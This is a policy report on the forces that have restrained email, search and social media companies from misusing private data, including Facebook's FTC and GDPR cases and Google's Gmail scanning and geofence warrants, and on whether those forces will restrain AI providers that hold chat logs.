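# What has restrained large holders of private data, and whether it will restrain AI providers

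## Who holds intimate data, what counts as abuse, and what might prevent it

Companies that run email, search, social media and ride-hailing services are data holders. They store personal records about billions of people and can read most of what they store. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, AI providers have become a new kind of data holder. An AI provider runs a chatbot or an agent (an AI system that takes actions for a user, such as sending email) and keeps the records its users create. The most revealing of these records is the chat log, which contains a user's prompts and the model's replies, with times and account details.

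The older holders have had about twenty years to misuse the data they hold, and some have. But the known abuses are narrower than their access would have allowed, and there are several rival explanations: the law, fear of losing customers, staff who would object, limits on what courts can demand, a lack of profit in abuse, or systems that shut the company out of its own data. It matters which of these restrained them, because only some may apply to AI providers.

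### One user, several holders

Nora is a hypothetical 44-year-old school accountant. She has found a lump in her breast, owes $9,000 on credit cards her husband doesn't know about, and is thinking of leaving him.

Her email host stores the clinic's appointment letter, her card statements and a lawyer's fee quote. Other people wrote most of these documents, which makes them hard to deny. Her search engine has short queries, such as "breast lump painless" at 1:10 a.m. and "hide debt divorce" two days later. An analyst could guess at her troubles from these searches, but not at how they are connected or whether she was searching on her sister's behalf. The social network has her friends, her photographs, her private messages (unless encryption keeps the company out) and a record of her repeated visits to an old boyfriend's profile. A ride-hailing company has records of two trips to an oncology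 clinic.

Then one evening she opens a chatbot and writes four paragraphs. She asks whether to tell her husband about the lump before or after she tells him about the money, and whether he could use the debt against her in a custody fight. The chatbot's reply ends with a question about how he usually reacts, and she answers it.

This record reveals far more than any of the others about what she fears and what she means to do. *Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2026) draws the same contrast between search queries, which are typically short, and long chatbot conversations, in which users describe symptoms, ask for legal advice and gradually reveal sensitive context. *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court* (Waldvogel and De Vynck, 2026) quotes Michael Price, a defence lawyer, on what this means for an investigator: "There's no guessing at what your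 thought process is."

That is a little too strong, because Nora might be drafting a short story, and someone reading the log can't always tell a confession from an invention. A chat log is better evidence than email of what was on her mind, but weaker evidence of what happened. One company may also hold both. Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* reports that Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon routinely merge chatbot interactions with search queries, purchases and social media activity. An agent with access to her inbox, files and screen would bring still more of her data together.

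Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, asked 300 American ChatGPT users to rate the sensitivity of 14 kinds of personal information. About 82% rated chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive, which placed them above email contents and social media posts but below text messages and phone calls.

### Why people tell a chatbot more

*Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurement of what people disclose. It draws on about 138,000 conversations from 300 recruited users, who used European privacy law to obtain their own ChatGPT histories and then donated them. Participants revealed personal data in 35% of conversations, most often locations, then details of family and friends, then health. Both the frequency and the variety of these disclosures rose over time. The study admitted only people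 with at least 100 past conversations, so its sample is limited to committed users. A language model labelled the conversations, and it matched human annotators on personal data 79% of the time.

The format is part of the explanation. A chatbot invites complete thoughts and follow-up questions, so people spell out their intentions, as The Star's *AI complicates old Internet privacy risks* notes. Its replies also prompt people to reveal more. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026) describes an experiment by Lee and colleagues in which a chatbot's disclosures about "itself" led users to disclose more on sensitive topics. Karnam and colleagues found human-like language, such as expressions of feeling, in 47% of ChatGPT's messages, and the share roughly doubled over the period they studied.

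Some people also confide in chatbots because they can't easily talk to anyone else. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) lists cost, distance, stigma and a shortage of therapists among the reasons people discuss their mental health with a chatbot. A computer science student interviewed for *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026) described typing out fears "that'd be hard for me to even share with a close friend". In the survey behind DuckDuckGo's *The AI Privacy Problem* (2026), a third of users said they tell chatbots things they keep from other people, though DuckDuckGo sells privacy products and has an interest in the answer. OpenAI estimates that more than a million people a week discuss suicide with ChatGPT.

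A popular theory holds that people open up to machines because a machine can't judge them, but the evidence is mixed. An experiment by Lucas and colleagues, summarised in *The Potential of Chatbots for Emotional Support and Promoting Mental Well-Being*, found people more willing to share personal information with an agent run by a machine than with one run by a human. A later study by Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues (2026), *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, found the opposite. In it, 373 people imagined a mental health consultation that ended with them being asked whether they ever saw or heard things that others don't. Everyone got the same script, with only the questioner changed. Willingness to answer averaged 4.78 for a doctor in the room, 4.23 for a doctor typing through a computer and 3.85 for a chatbot.

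That experiment measured what people said they would do in an imagined clinic, where the alternative was a doctor. Nora can't reach a doctor at one in the morning, so her alternative is to tell nobody. Format and availability probably explain more of the disclosure than any special trust in machines.

Naivety is only part of the explanation. Some users wrongly assume that medical confidentiality covers their chats. But when Tran and colleagues asked respondents to rate from 0 to 100 whether their chats would stay private, they averaged 40, which leans toward doubt. Nearly half of them had asked ChatGPT for health advice.

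### Three routes to harm

A data holder abuses a record when it uses the record against the interests of the person concerned, or lets someone else do so, without that person's informed consent. There is some support for making consent the test. Tran and colleagues showed each respondent 30 short scenarios in which somebody received their ChatGPT conversations. Scenarios were less acceptable when the data was collected without telling the user. It made no detectable difference whether the recipient was a hospital or a big technology company, or whether the purpose was research or advertising. The effect of consent was small, though, at about four points in a hundred, and people disliked most of the scenarios whatever the details.

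Harm can reach Nora by three routes:

- Company use: the company itself decides to put her data to work, for instance by training a model on her chats or by letting advertisers reach people worried about debt.
- Insider misuse: an employee or contractor looks at her records for ends the company has not approved, perhaps because he knows her husband.
- Compelled disclosure: a court or government agency requires the company to hand her records over.

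Theft by outsiders is a fourth route. This report covers it only where it affects a restraint, for example when encryption meant to stop hackers also prevents staff from reading the data.

Some cases are hard to classify. Bekos and colleagues examined the websites of 42 chatbot platforms and found that 21 passed conversation titles to third-party trackers, and nine passed on users' prompts word for word. This is company use, but possibly nobody at those companies decided on it, since the platforms carry the same advertising and analytics scripts as any online shop. Compelled disclosure is often not abuse. A company that obeys a valid warrant in a murder case has done nothing wrong. Its choice came earlier, when it decided how much data to keep. That decision matters because, as the digital rights group EFF warns, police and private litigants eventually seek access to any large store of user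 data.

### When abuse pays

The economist Gary Becker treated crime as an ordinary choice. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that a person commits an offence if the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. Offenders, on this view, differ from other people in their costs and benefits, and need not differ in their basic motives. Adapted to a data holder, the idea gives a simple rule. The holder refrains when

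G < p × L + C

where G is the expected gain from the abuse, p the probability of detection, L the loss if detection comes, and C the cost of carrying the abuse out.

Suppose an email company hosts the mail of several hundred legislators and their aides. A bill would cost the company $200 million, and a damaging secret about a committee chair would be enough to kill it, so G is $200 million. Exposure would cost $10 billion in fines, lost customers and ruined careers, and its probability is 1%, so the expected cost is $100 million. Finding the secret would take 400 investigators a year at $300,000 each, or $120 million. The right-hand side is therefore $220 million, which is more than G, so the company does not search the mail.

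If a language model can read the same mail for $2 million, the right-hand side drops to $102 million and the abuse becomes profitable, even though the law, the penalty and the character of the management haven't changed. The chance of detection would have to rise to almost 2% to restore the balance. It would more likely fall, because there would be 400 fewer potential witnesses.

The numbers are invented, but the worry about C is real. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Spying*, argues that the need for human labour has always limited mass spying, because anyone could record a million conversations but someone still had to listen and make sense of them. AI can now do the sorting and summarising.

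Six forces might keep a holder on the right side of the inequality, and they act on different terms.

- Regulation, meaning privacy statutes and the agencies that enforce them, raises L through fines, and raises p where an agency can demand documents.
- Reputation raises L, since users and advertisers can leave.
- Employee norms, the shared sense among staff of what one does not do with user data, raise C when people refuse to help and p when they talk.
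- Limits on court access are the rules on who may demand records and how, such as the Stored Communications Act (SCA), the US law of 1986 that limits when certain online services may disclose the contents of users' communications.
- Business incentives set G. A company that lives on subscriptions has less use for Nora's debts than one that sells advertising, and Schneier expects advertisers to push providers towards using conversations.
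- Technical design, such as encryption to which only the user has the key, can raise C until the abuse is impossible.

The model treats the holder as a single decision-maker, but the manager who earns the bonus is rarely the shareholder who pays the fine, and a snooping employee weighs personal gains and risks, not the company's $10 billion. It also assumes that somebody knows p, and it ignores people who would refuse whatever the gain. In the formula, doubling the penalty deters as much as doubling the chance of being caught, but Becker reports a common view among people with judicial experience that the chance matters more. The model also fits secret wrongdoing far better than the other cases. When a company announces in its terms of service that it will train on chats, there is nothing to detect, and the only question is whether users will put up with it. When disclosure is compelled,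 the prosecutor or the opposing party gains, and the holder may get only trouble.

### What a clean record is worth

Nobody has publicly shown a large email, search or social media company blackmailing a politician with his own messages. This is evidence of restraint only to the extent that such abuse would have been detected.

The nearest known case is at a telephone company, Telecom Italia. In the 2000s, Milan prosecutors investigated its head of security, Giuliano Tavaroli, through whom every authorised wiretap request passed. According to EDRi's *Telecom Italia wiretapping scandal*, magistrates searching the computers of a private investigator, Emanuele Cipriani, found a huge archive of files on politicians, magistrates, footballers and referees, and apparently also wiretaps that could have been used for blackmail. Telecom Italia (2008) described itself as a party damaged by its former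 security department, which would make this insider misuse. But whether misuse by a head of security counts as insider misuse or company use depends on who else knew.

*How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, by Dyck, Morse and Zingales, estimates that only a third of corporate accounting frauds are ordinarily detected. When the auditing firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after the Enron scandal, its former clients came under unusual scrutiny, which exposed frauds that had begun earlier. The paper bases its estimate on a comparison of the frauds found then with those found in normal times.

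Suppose that detection works equally well for the abuse of email, that companies have blackmailed five politicians, and that each case is as likely to surface as the next, independently of the others. The chance that all five stayed secret is two thirds to the fifth power, or 13%, so a clean record would be substantial evidence that this hadn't happened. If only one case in twenty comes to light, the chance rises to 77%, and a clean record is very weak evidence. With a hundred victims, it falls below 1% even at that lower detection rate. Routine blackmail would therefore almost certainly have come out by now, but a handful of cases might not have.

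Blackmail probably belongs nearer the low figure, because auditors and investors read a company's accounts, while a blackmailed senator has every reason to keep quiet. A commenter on the blog worldspiritsockpuppet points out that outsiders mostly hear of blackmail when it has failed and the secret gets out. A large scheme is easier to detect, though, because it needs many people. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examined all reported fraud cases in large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and found that detection relied on employees, the media and industry regulators more than on investors, auditors or the Securities and Exchange Commission. That finding is less reassuring for a future in which software does the reading and fewer employees have anything to report.

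Some abuse would have no victim to complain. On the day of the 2010 congressional elections, Facebook showed some 60 million users a reminder to vote, and about 340,000 more people voted as a result, according to Quartz's *Five subtle ways Facebook could influence the US presidential election this fall*. In 2014, the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain pointed out in The New Republic's *Facebook Could Decide an Election Without Anyone Ever Finding Out* that the company could send such reminders only to supporters of one side. Users who got no reminder would notice nothing. Detecting the abuse would require access to the code or the logs, and so either an employee willing to talk or an investigator with the power to demand them.

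## Facebook under US and European privacy regulators

Regulation is the restraint most people would name first, and Facebook has probably faced more of it than any other data holder. The company, renamed Meta in 2021, has been under a US privacy order since 2012 and a stricter European law since 2018. If regulators can restrain a company that profits from what it knows about people, the effect should be visible in Facebook's conduct.

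### How the FTC polices privacy

The United States has no general privacy statute for companies, so the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection and competition agency, polices privacy under a law against "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers on a point that matters to them. It is unfair if it does them substantial harm that they can't reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs. Deception is usually the easier charge, because the agency can compare what a company promised with what it did.

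Under this law, though, the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deception. It can threaten to sue, and the company then typically signs a consent order, a settlement that binds its future conduct. The FTC can fine the company only if it breaks that order. Facebook's first order exposed it to penalties of up to $16,000 per violation, according to eWeek's *Facebook, FTC Settlement on User-Privacy Issues Approved*. In the inequality adapted from Becker, a consent order raises L, the loss if a breach is detected, but only for breaches after the order.

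That first order became final in August 2012. The FTC had charged that Facebook told people they could keep their information private and then repeatedly let others see it. Facebook had to get users' express consent before sharing anything beyond their privacy settings, and it had to run a comprehensive privacy programme. The FTC announced that an independent third party would audit the programme every two years, and the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth notes that these assessments were to continue for 20 years. One commissioner, Thomas Rosch, voted against the order because Facebook had expressly denied liability and he wasn't sure that the wording covered every claim made on its platform.

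### Cambridge Analytica

In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at Cambridge University, put a personality quiz on Facebook. About 270,000 people installed it. Facebook then let apps collect data about installers' friends too, so the quiz obtained data from about 87 million profiles (ABC News, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion*, 2026). That is more than 300 profiles for each person who installed it. The data went to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that worked on Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. Someone like Nora could have had her data collected without ever hearing of the quiz if just one of her friends installed it.

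Kogan broke Facebook's rules when he passed the data on, but Facebook had built its platform to let him collect it. The FTC (2019) later alleged that this arrangement violated the 2012 order. Facebook had put a notice on its main privacy page saying that friends' apps could receive a user's data. Four months after the order became final, it removed the notice but kept sharing the data. Even users who chose the strictest setting had their data shared unless they found a separate page for apps. In April 2014 the company promised to stop apps from collecting friends' data, but it told developers with existing apps that they had another year, and by the FTC's account some sharing continued until at least June 2018. Facebook didn't screen developers before giving them access, and whether it punished rule-breakers often depended on whether it was making money from them.

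The audits missed all this. PricewaterhouseCoopers, which carried them out, told the FTC that Facebook's privacy controls had worked effectively in the two years to February 2017, although Facebook had known about Kogan's sale since December 2015. The FTC received numerous complaints between 2012 and 2018, some of them from the privacy campaign group EPIC, but never charged Facebook with any violation in that period, according to the timeline in EPIC's *Facebook's 2011 FTC Consent Order*. For six years the order had increased the penalty for getting caught but did very little to make getting caught more likely. Christopher Wylie, a former Cambridge Analytica employee, finally exposed the affair in March 2018 by talking to journalists. Dyck and colleagues found that accounting fraud often comes to light the same way.

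### The $5 billion order

In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and to accept a new 20-year order, without admitting wrongdoing. Much of the order appears to fix weaknesses in the old one. The outside assessor must now gather facts independently and may not rely mainly on management's assertions. The FTC can remove the assessor, and Facebook may not mislead the assessor. The company must review the privacy effects of every new or changed product before launch and record its decisions. It has 30 days to report any incident that compromises the data of 500 or more users.

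The order also requires an independent committee of the board to oversee privacy, and only a supermajority of the board can dismiss the committee's members. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, and the compliance officers must certify every quarter that the privacy programme complies with the order, and a false certificate exposes the signer to civil and criminal penalties. Personal certification is meant to make a manager who gains from an abuse share in the penalty.

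One of the charges concerned Facebook's own use of phone numbers. Facebook had asked people for their numbers to secure their accounts, then used them for advertising without telling them. No outside app, hacker or rogue researcher was involved; the company had found a second use for data it already held. The new order bans the use of numbers given for a security feature in advertising, but it does not cover the rest of the advertising system.

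The penalty was almost 20 times the largest privacy penalty any authority had imposed before. It equalled about 33 days of Facebook's 2018 revenue of $55.8 billion, or a little under a quarter of that year's profit of $22.1 billion. When news of the settlement leaked on 12 July 2019, the shares rose by nearly 2%, which added roughly twice the fine to the company's market value. Investors had been expecting a large fine since April, when Facebook set aside $3 billion, and were presumably relieved that it was no worse. They had reacted more strongly to the scandal itself, when the shares fell almost 7% on the first trading day after the story broke in March 2018, though the price had recovered by May.

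Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement. Rohit Chopra objected that it left the business model and its incentives unchanged and shielded executives from liability. Rebecca Slaughter would have preferred to take the company and Zuckerberg to court.

### Claims that followed

The FTC's penalty was one of several sums the company had to pay. *The $459 Million Cambridge Analytica Reckoning Buried in Meta's Teen Safety Settlement* (Kint, 2026) lists most of the others shown in the table below. Kint runs a trade association of publishers, who compete with Meta for advertising.

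| Recipient | Year | Amount | Ground or status |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Information Commissioner | 2018 | £500,000 | The maximum under British law before the GDPR |
| FTC | 2019 | $5 billion | Breach of the 2012 order |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | 2019 | $100 million | Misleading investors about the risk of misuse |
| Facebook users | 2022 | $725 million | Class action over sharing with third parties |
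| Meta itself, from its directors' insurers | 2025 | $190 million | Shareholders' suit on the company's behalf |
| 46 states and two territories | 2026 | $459 million | Part of a larger settlement over harm to children |
| New Mexico | 2026 | $25 billion | Meta says it will appeal |

Shareholders sued Zuckerberg and other directors in Delaware for failing to stop repeated privacy violations and for paying the FTC too much. They argued that the board had used the company's money to protect Zuckerberg from personal liability (Claims Journal, 2025), and they sought at least $7 billion. It was the first claim for failure of board oversight to reach trial in Delaware, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta’s $190 Million Settlement Gets Approval* (2026). The trial opened on 16 July 2025, and the parties settled after a day of testimony, before Zuckerberg had to appear. The directors agreed to changes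 in privacy oversight and whistleblower protection. Insurance covered the $190 million settlement, and the executives paid none of it themselves, according to Outlook Business' *Meta Directors, Including Mark Zuckerberg, Agree to $190 Mn Settlement*.

If the investors were right, a board will spend billions of dollars of shareholders' money to protect one man from a regulator. That would be a strong argument for penalties on individuals, but the case settled, so no court decided whether the investors were right.

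The penalty in New Mexico, a small state, was of a different order of magnitude. New Mexico refused to join the other states and went to trial, and in September 2026 a jury found 26 statements by Meta and its leaders misleading. The jurors multiplied those statements by the number of people in the state who might have seen them and arrived at about 43.9 million violations. At $5,000 each, the maximum penalty was nearly $219.5 billion, which Judge Francis Mathew cut to $25 billion, about an eighth of Meta's 2025 revenue. Hendricks (2026) calculates in *'No corporation is too powerful'* that interest adds some $10 million a day.

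New Mexico's $25 billion penalty against Meta may not survive. Meta argues that the state never proved that any particular resident saw the statements, let alone relied on them. Lawyers interviewed in *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed* (Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026) think that argument is good. Eric Goldman, a law professor, asked, "How many times can a single person be duped by the same entity?" Even so, Meta itself proposed paying at most $3.45 billion, which is well over half of what the federal government had settled for on behalf of the whole country.

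### The attempt to tighten the order

In May 2023 the FTC tried to change the 2020 order (the 2019 settlement, which a court approved in April 2020) to bar Meta from using minors' data for advertising or in its algorithms, and to block new products until the assessor found no weaknesses in the privacy programme. MediaPost's *Court Revives Meta Challenge To Proposed FTC Privacy Restrictions* reports that the FTC cited both "several gaps and weaknesses" that the assessor had found and coding errors in Messenger Kids, a chat app for children, that had let them talk to people their parents hadn't approved. Kelley Drye's *FTC Attempts End Run to Ban Meta from “Monetizing” Minors’ Data* reports that even Alvaro Bedoya, a commissioner who voted for the proposal, wondered whether the part about minors was closely enough related to the original violations.

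Since then, the FTC and Meta have fought over who may change the settlement. The FTC's *Order to Show Cause Why the Commission Should Not Modify the Order* relied on a statute that lets the agency reopen its orders "at any time" if facts have changed or the public interest requires it. Meta (2024) replied that a settlement can't change without the consent of the party that signed it. Meta's position has some merit. A company that pays $5 billion to end a dispute expects it to end, and if the agency can rewrite the terms a few years later, the next company has less reason to settle. But an order that nobody can update remains tied to the technology of the time it was written. This one predates chatbots, and Yuan and Swift (2026), in *US FTC fights Meta’s fresh attempt to stop reopening*, note that the proceedings could end with a ban on training AI on minors' data.

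Judge Timothy Kelly first ruled against Meta, finding that he had no jurisdiction. In March 2024, an appeals court refused to halt the FTC while the court considered Meta's five constitutional objections, writing that "none has a likelihood of success" (Fortune, 2024). In May 2025, the appeals court revived Meta's other argument and sent the case back to Kelly. Meta asked him for an injunction, which the government opposed in April 2026, according to MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta’s renewed attempt to stop reopening* (2026). At the latest hearing covered in Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*, Meta's lawyer was still arguing that the court, not the FTC, has authority over the settlement. After more than three years, the restrictions have not taken effect.

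### What European law adds

American law mostly requires companies to tell the truth about what they do with personal data. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, limits what they may do with it, even if they are candid. A company needs a legal basis for any use of personal data. Three of the six bases matter for advertising: the user's consent, necessity for a contract with the user, and a "legitimate interest" of the company that the user's own interests don't override. The company must also stick to the purposes it has stated and collect no more data than it needs for them. Fines can reach 4% of worldwide annual revenue.

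When the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect, Facebook stopped relying on consent as its legal basis for personalised advertising and argued instead that the ads were part of the service its users had contracted for. The Austrian privacy lawyer Max Schrems and his organisation, noyb, filed complaints the same day. The complaints went to Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises Facebook's parent company, Meta, because its European headquarters are in Dublin. The Irish regulator was at first inclined to accept the contract argument, but its counterparts in other countries overruled it, and in January 2023 it fined Meta €390 million.

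Meta then switched to legitimate interest as its legal basis. In July 2023 the EU's Court of Justice, in a case that had started with the German competition authority, held that this basis couldn't support personalised advertising without consent either. The court also remarked that users who refused consent could be offered an equivalent service, "if necessary for an appropriate fee". Meta acted on that remark, and from November 2023 Europeans could either accept personalised ads or pay €9.99 a month on the web, or €12.99 on a phone, to see no ads.

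Users may not be consenting freely when refusal costs €120 a year. In April 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, said that large platforms usually cannot obtain valid consent by offering only a choice between paying and agreeing. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Meta €200 million for using this model from March to November 2024. The fine was imposed under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, which sets competition rules for the largest platforms. By then Meta had lowered the price and added a free version with ads that were less personalised. In December 2025 the Commission announced that Meta would give users a clearer choice between full and reduced personalisation from January 2026.

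These fines are tiny relative to Meta's revenue. The €390 million was a little more than one day of its sales in 2022, and the €200 million was about half a day in 2024. (Meta's largest GDPR fine, €1.2 billion in 2023, concerned transfers of data to the United States.) But the orders behind the fines gave users a way to refuse part of the use of their data for advertising, which no American order has done. Getting that option took more than seven years, and Meta ran personalised advertising throughout. Other national regulators can use the GDPR against other kinds of data holder, as Italy's did against OpenAI.

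### Did regulation work?

Third-party access has changed most. An app like Kogan's could not collect hundreds of friends' profiles per user today. It is less clear how much credit regulators deserve, because Facebook had announced the change in 2014, before the scandal, and had a commercial reason for it, since data is worth more to the company that holds it if developers can't copy it. The clean-up after the scandal was incomplete. Facebook had promised to tell users when apps misused their data, but according to Hendricks, Mathew found that it had notified users about two apps out of thousands. Meta's lawyers answered at trial that in five years of gathering evidence the state had found only one other data breach.

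Internal review and documentation have grown too. Meta says it has spent more than $5.5 billion on its privacy programme since 2019, according to The Record's *Meta loses court bid seeking to stop FTC from reopening privacy order*. If that figure is accurate, Meta has spent more on complying than on the penalty.

Meta has not reduced the amount of personal data it collects or uses for advertising. Its revenue rose from $55.8 billion in 2018 to about $201 billion in 2025, almost all of it from advertising, and it has started using people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose their ads.

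Critics conclude that fines are a cost of doing business. The $5 billion fine was 3% of the roughly $167 billion that Facebook took in from 2012 to 2018, the years in which the FTC says it was breaking its first order. That ratio shows that Meta could afford the fine, and the share price suggests that investors didn't expect the new order to affect the advertising business. But the ratio is weak evidence about deterrence, which depends on the extra money the company made by misleading people (G in the inequality). Most of the $167 billion would have come in anyway, and nobody has published a good estimate of G.

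Defenders of the orders reply that the required reviews and certificates matter more than the fine. An employee who has to write a privacy review before launch creates a record, and an executive who has to sign a certificate has a reason to read it. This should raise p, the probability of detection, and there is some evidence that it did. Under the old order, auditors reported no problems while outsiders improperly held 87 million profiles. Under the new one, the assessor found faults and the FTC based its 2023 case on them, but that case is still unresolved in court.

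The defenders are probably right about process, but the critics are right about the business. A ban on deception requires a company's conduct to match its promises, so a company can comply by behaving better or by promising less. Facebook got into trouble over phone numbers because it had told people the numbers were for security. If it had prominently disclosed that it also used them for advertising, the FTC would have lost most of its case. An AI provider that plainly discloses that it trains on chats, or uses them to sell advertising, faces little risk from this kind of law. European law poses a greater risk if the provider can't hold out for as many years as Meta did.

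### Orders to delete models

A fine lets a company keep whatever it built with the data. In a few cases the FTC has required the company to delete that as well. The clearest case is Everalbum, a California company whose app, Ever, stored people's photographs. The FTC alleged that Everalbum misled users about when it applied face recognition to their pictures, kept photographs it had promised to delete when people closed their accounts, and used some users' photographs to develop face recognition technology. A settlement finalized in 2021 required Everalbum to delete the photographs from closed accounts and the models and algorithms it had developed with users' pictures.

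The FTC bases these deletion orders on the same ban on unfair and deceptive practices. A company shouldn't keep the proceeds of a deception, including any model trained on the data. Deletion directly reduces G in the inequality, so it can deter a company too rich to care about a fine. Chopra welcomed the Everalbum settlement as a course correction, because earlier settlements had let violators keep algorithms that drew much of their value from data the violators shouldn't have had. The 2019 settlement let Facebook keep its advertising models. The FTC ordered Cambridge Analytica to delete its data and the algorithms derived from it, but by then the firm was bankrupt.

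An order to delete a model could hurt an AI provider much more than any fine so far. Training spreads the influence of a chat log across billions of numerical weights, and nobody can yet reliably remove one person's conversations, so full compliance could mean going back to an older version of the model and retraining it at enormous cost. That cost also makes it doubtful that a regulator would insist. Everalbum was a small company and had already shut its photo app when it settled, so the settlement disrupted few users. An agency that ordered the deletion of a chatbot would have to justify the decision to hundreds of millions of users.

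## Google's retreat from scanning email and storing location histories

Facebook kept its advertising business through every order and fine. Google also makes most of its money from advertising, yet it has twice given up a use of intimate data when no regulator had told it to. In 2017 it stopped using the contents of people's email to choose their ads. Between December 2023 and July 2025 it moved its records of where people had been from its own servers to their phones. Whatever led Google to make these changes might also restrain other companies.

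### Email as a source for advertising

Gmail opened in 2004 as a free service paid for by advertising, and Google's software chose the ads by analysing the text of users' messages. Plaintiffs in a later lawsuit alleged that programs called Content Onebox and Changeling interpreted messages while they were still in transit, that another called Nemo worked out how best to make money from them, and that Google stored the results indefinitely in user profiles. If Nora's bank emailed her a card statement, the software could mark her as a prospect for a debt consolidation loan before she had opened it, without any employee reading it.

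Nora had accepted Google's terms, but her bank might use another email service and never have accepted them. That weakened Google's legal position, because federal and Californian wiretap laws restrict the interception of messages in transit. In the U.S. District Court's *In re Google Inc. Gmail Litigation* (2013), Judge Lucy Koh let much of an early case go ahead. Google had argued that its users consented to the scanning and that scanning was an ordinary part of its business. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, Koh found Google's disclosures too unclear to establish consent. She also accepted, for the time being, the plaintiffs' claim that an email service could work without this kind of scanning.

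Daniel Matera, who had no Gmail account, brought a new suit with others in September 2015. Their first settlement with Google would have required only technical changes to the scanning system, and Koh rejected it in March 2017. She called the proposed public notice "difficult to understand", according to Fortune (2017), and objected that it didn't clearly disclose that Google scanned outsiders' emails to build advertising profiles of the Gmail users who received them.

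Three months later Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, announced that the company would stop. In *As G Suite gains traction in the enterprise*, Greene (2017) wrote that G Suite, Google's office software for businesses, already kept email out of ad targeting and that free Gmail would now do the same. She didn't mention the lawsuit. In July the parties submitted a new settlement that turned the promise into a court-ordered ban. According to MediaPost's *Google's Settlement Over Gmail Scans Moves Forward*, users received no damages, and the lawyers who brought the case could receive up to $2.2 million.

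The lawsuit is at best part of the reason Google stopped, even though the timing suggests that it forced the company to. Wiretap law covers only messages in transit, and at the hearing described in Courthouse News' *Judge Ready to Approve Gmail Data-Mining Deal*, Google's lawyer, Whitty Somvichian, acknowledged that the company could have built software to scan messages once they were in storage. Google could probably have met the legal objection by running much the same analysis a few seconds later, so it gave up more than wiretap law required.

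Google's efforts to win business customers explain more of its decision to stop scanning. Bergen (2017), in *Google Will Stop Reading Your Emails for Gmail Ads*, reported for Bloomberg that the decision came from the cloud unit, not the advertising team. Google was trying to win corporate customers from Microsoft and already had more than 3 million paying companies. These customers never saw the ads, but the difference between the paid and free versions confused some of them. SiliconANGLE (2017) wrote that Google had never scanned paying customers' messages, but Somvichian told Koh that it had "stopped" scanning mail for governments, universities and businesses as part of another case. A business unsure which account was right might well choose Microsoft rather than investigate.

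Consumers' objections seem to have mattered much less. Privacy groups had complained about the scanning since Gmail launched, but Gmail still grew to more than 1.2 billion users.

Stopping probably cost Google little, too. Google doesn't report what Gmail's ads earn, so outsiders can't calculate the loss. But it kept showing ads in Gmail and chose them using other data, such as search queries and YouTube viewing histories. A search for "debt consolidation loan" reveals more to advertisers about what someone wants to buy than her bank statement would.

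Google's software also went on processing every message to filter spam and phishing attempts and to suggest answers through a feature called Smart Reply. Google therefore could still read the mail, although it had stopped doing so for advertising. The court's ban lasted only three years, because Somvichian said the company had to be able to adapt as regulation changed. Google's public policy still ruled out using Gmail content for ads after the ban expired, which suggests that the commercial reasons outlasted the legal one.

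### How a geofence warrant works

Location History was an optional setting that recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, even when its owner wasn't using a Google app. It could place a phone within 20 metres and estimate which floor of a building it was on. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) reports that more than 500 million people had turned it on. Google repeatedly prompted them to do so, and warned Android users that their devices wouldn't "work correctly" without it. People used the record to look up restaurants they had liked, and Google used it to target advertising.

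Police found another use for it. When they had a crime but no suspect, they could ask a court for a geofence warrant, which orders a company to hand over data about every phone that was near a certain place at a certain time. In May 2019 a man with a gun robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Witnesses and cameras showed that he had apparently been talking on a phone as he approached, but the police learned little else. They obtained a geofence warrant and followed a procedure that Google had developed with law enforcement:

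1. The police drew a circle with a radius of 150 metres around the credit union and specified one hour, from 4:20 to 5:20 p.m. Google searched its records and returned the locations of 19 users, without names.
2. The police chose nine of the 19. Google supplied their movements over two hours, inside and outside the circle, still without names.
3. The police chose three of the nine, and Google supplied their names and contact details.

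One of the three was Okello Chatrie. His phone had entered the circle about ten minutes before the robbery and headed for a residential area immediately after it.

To find these 19 people, Google had to search far more accounts. Malwarebytes' *Supreme Court to decide whether geofence warrants are constitutional*, citing an analysis by EPIC, reports that each request meant searching essentially all 592 million accounts in the database. Leaving out the names gave people only limited protection. Three of the nine trails led to or from places such as homes, a school and a hospital, and a trail that ends at someone's home can identify them without a name. The warrant set no criteria for narrowing the list. The police at first asked for further data on all 19 users, and Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote that they narrowed their request only because Google insisted.

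Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016, 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. It told the Supreme Court in a brief (Google 2026) that since 2022 it had objected to more than 3,000 of these warrants as unconstitutional, usually by writing to the police and refusing to comply. In more than 2,500 of those cases the police never replied, which suggests that many of the warrants weren't essential to an investigation. One warrant in Albuquerque covered over 3,000 users, including more than a thousand people at a funeral at the Islamic Center of New Mexico. The main suspect wasn't among them, because he had never turned Location History on. The police withdrew that warrant after Google went to court.

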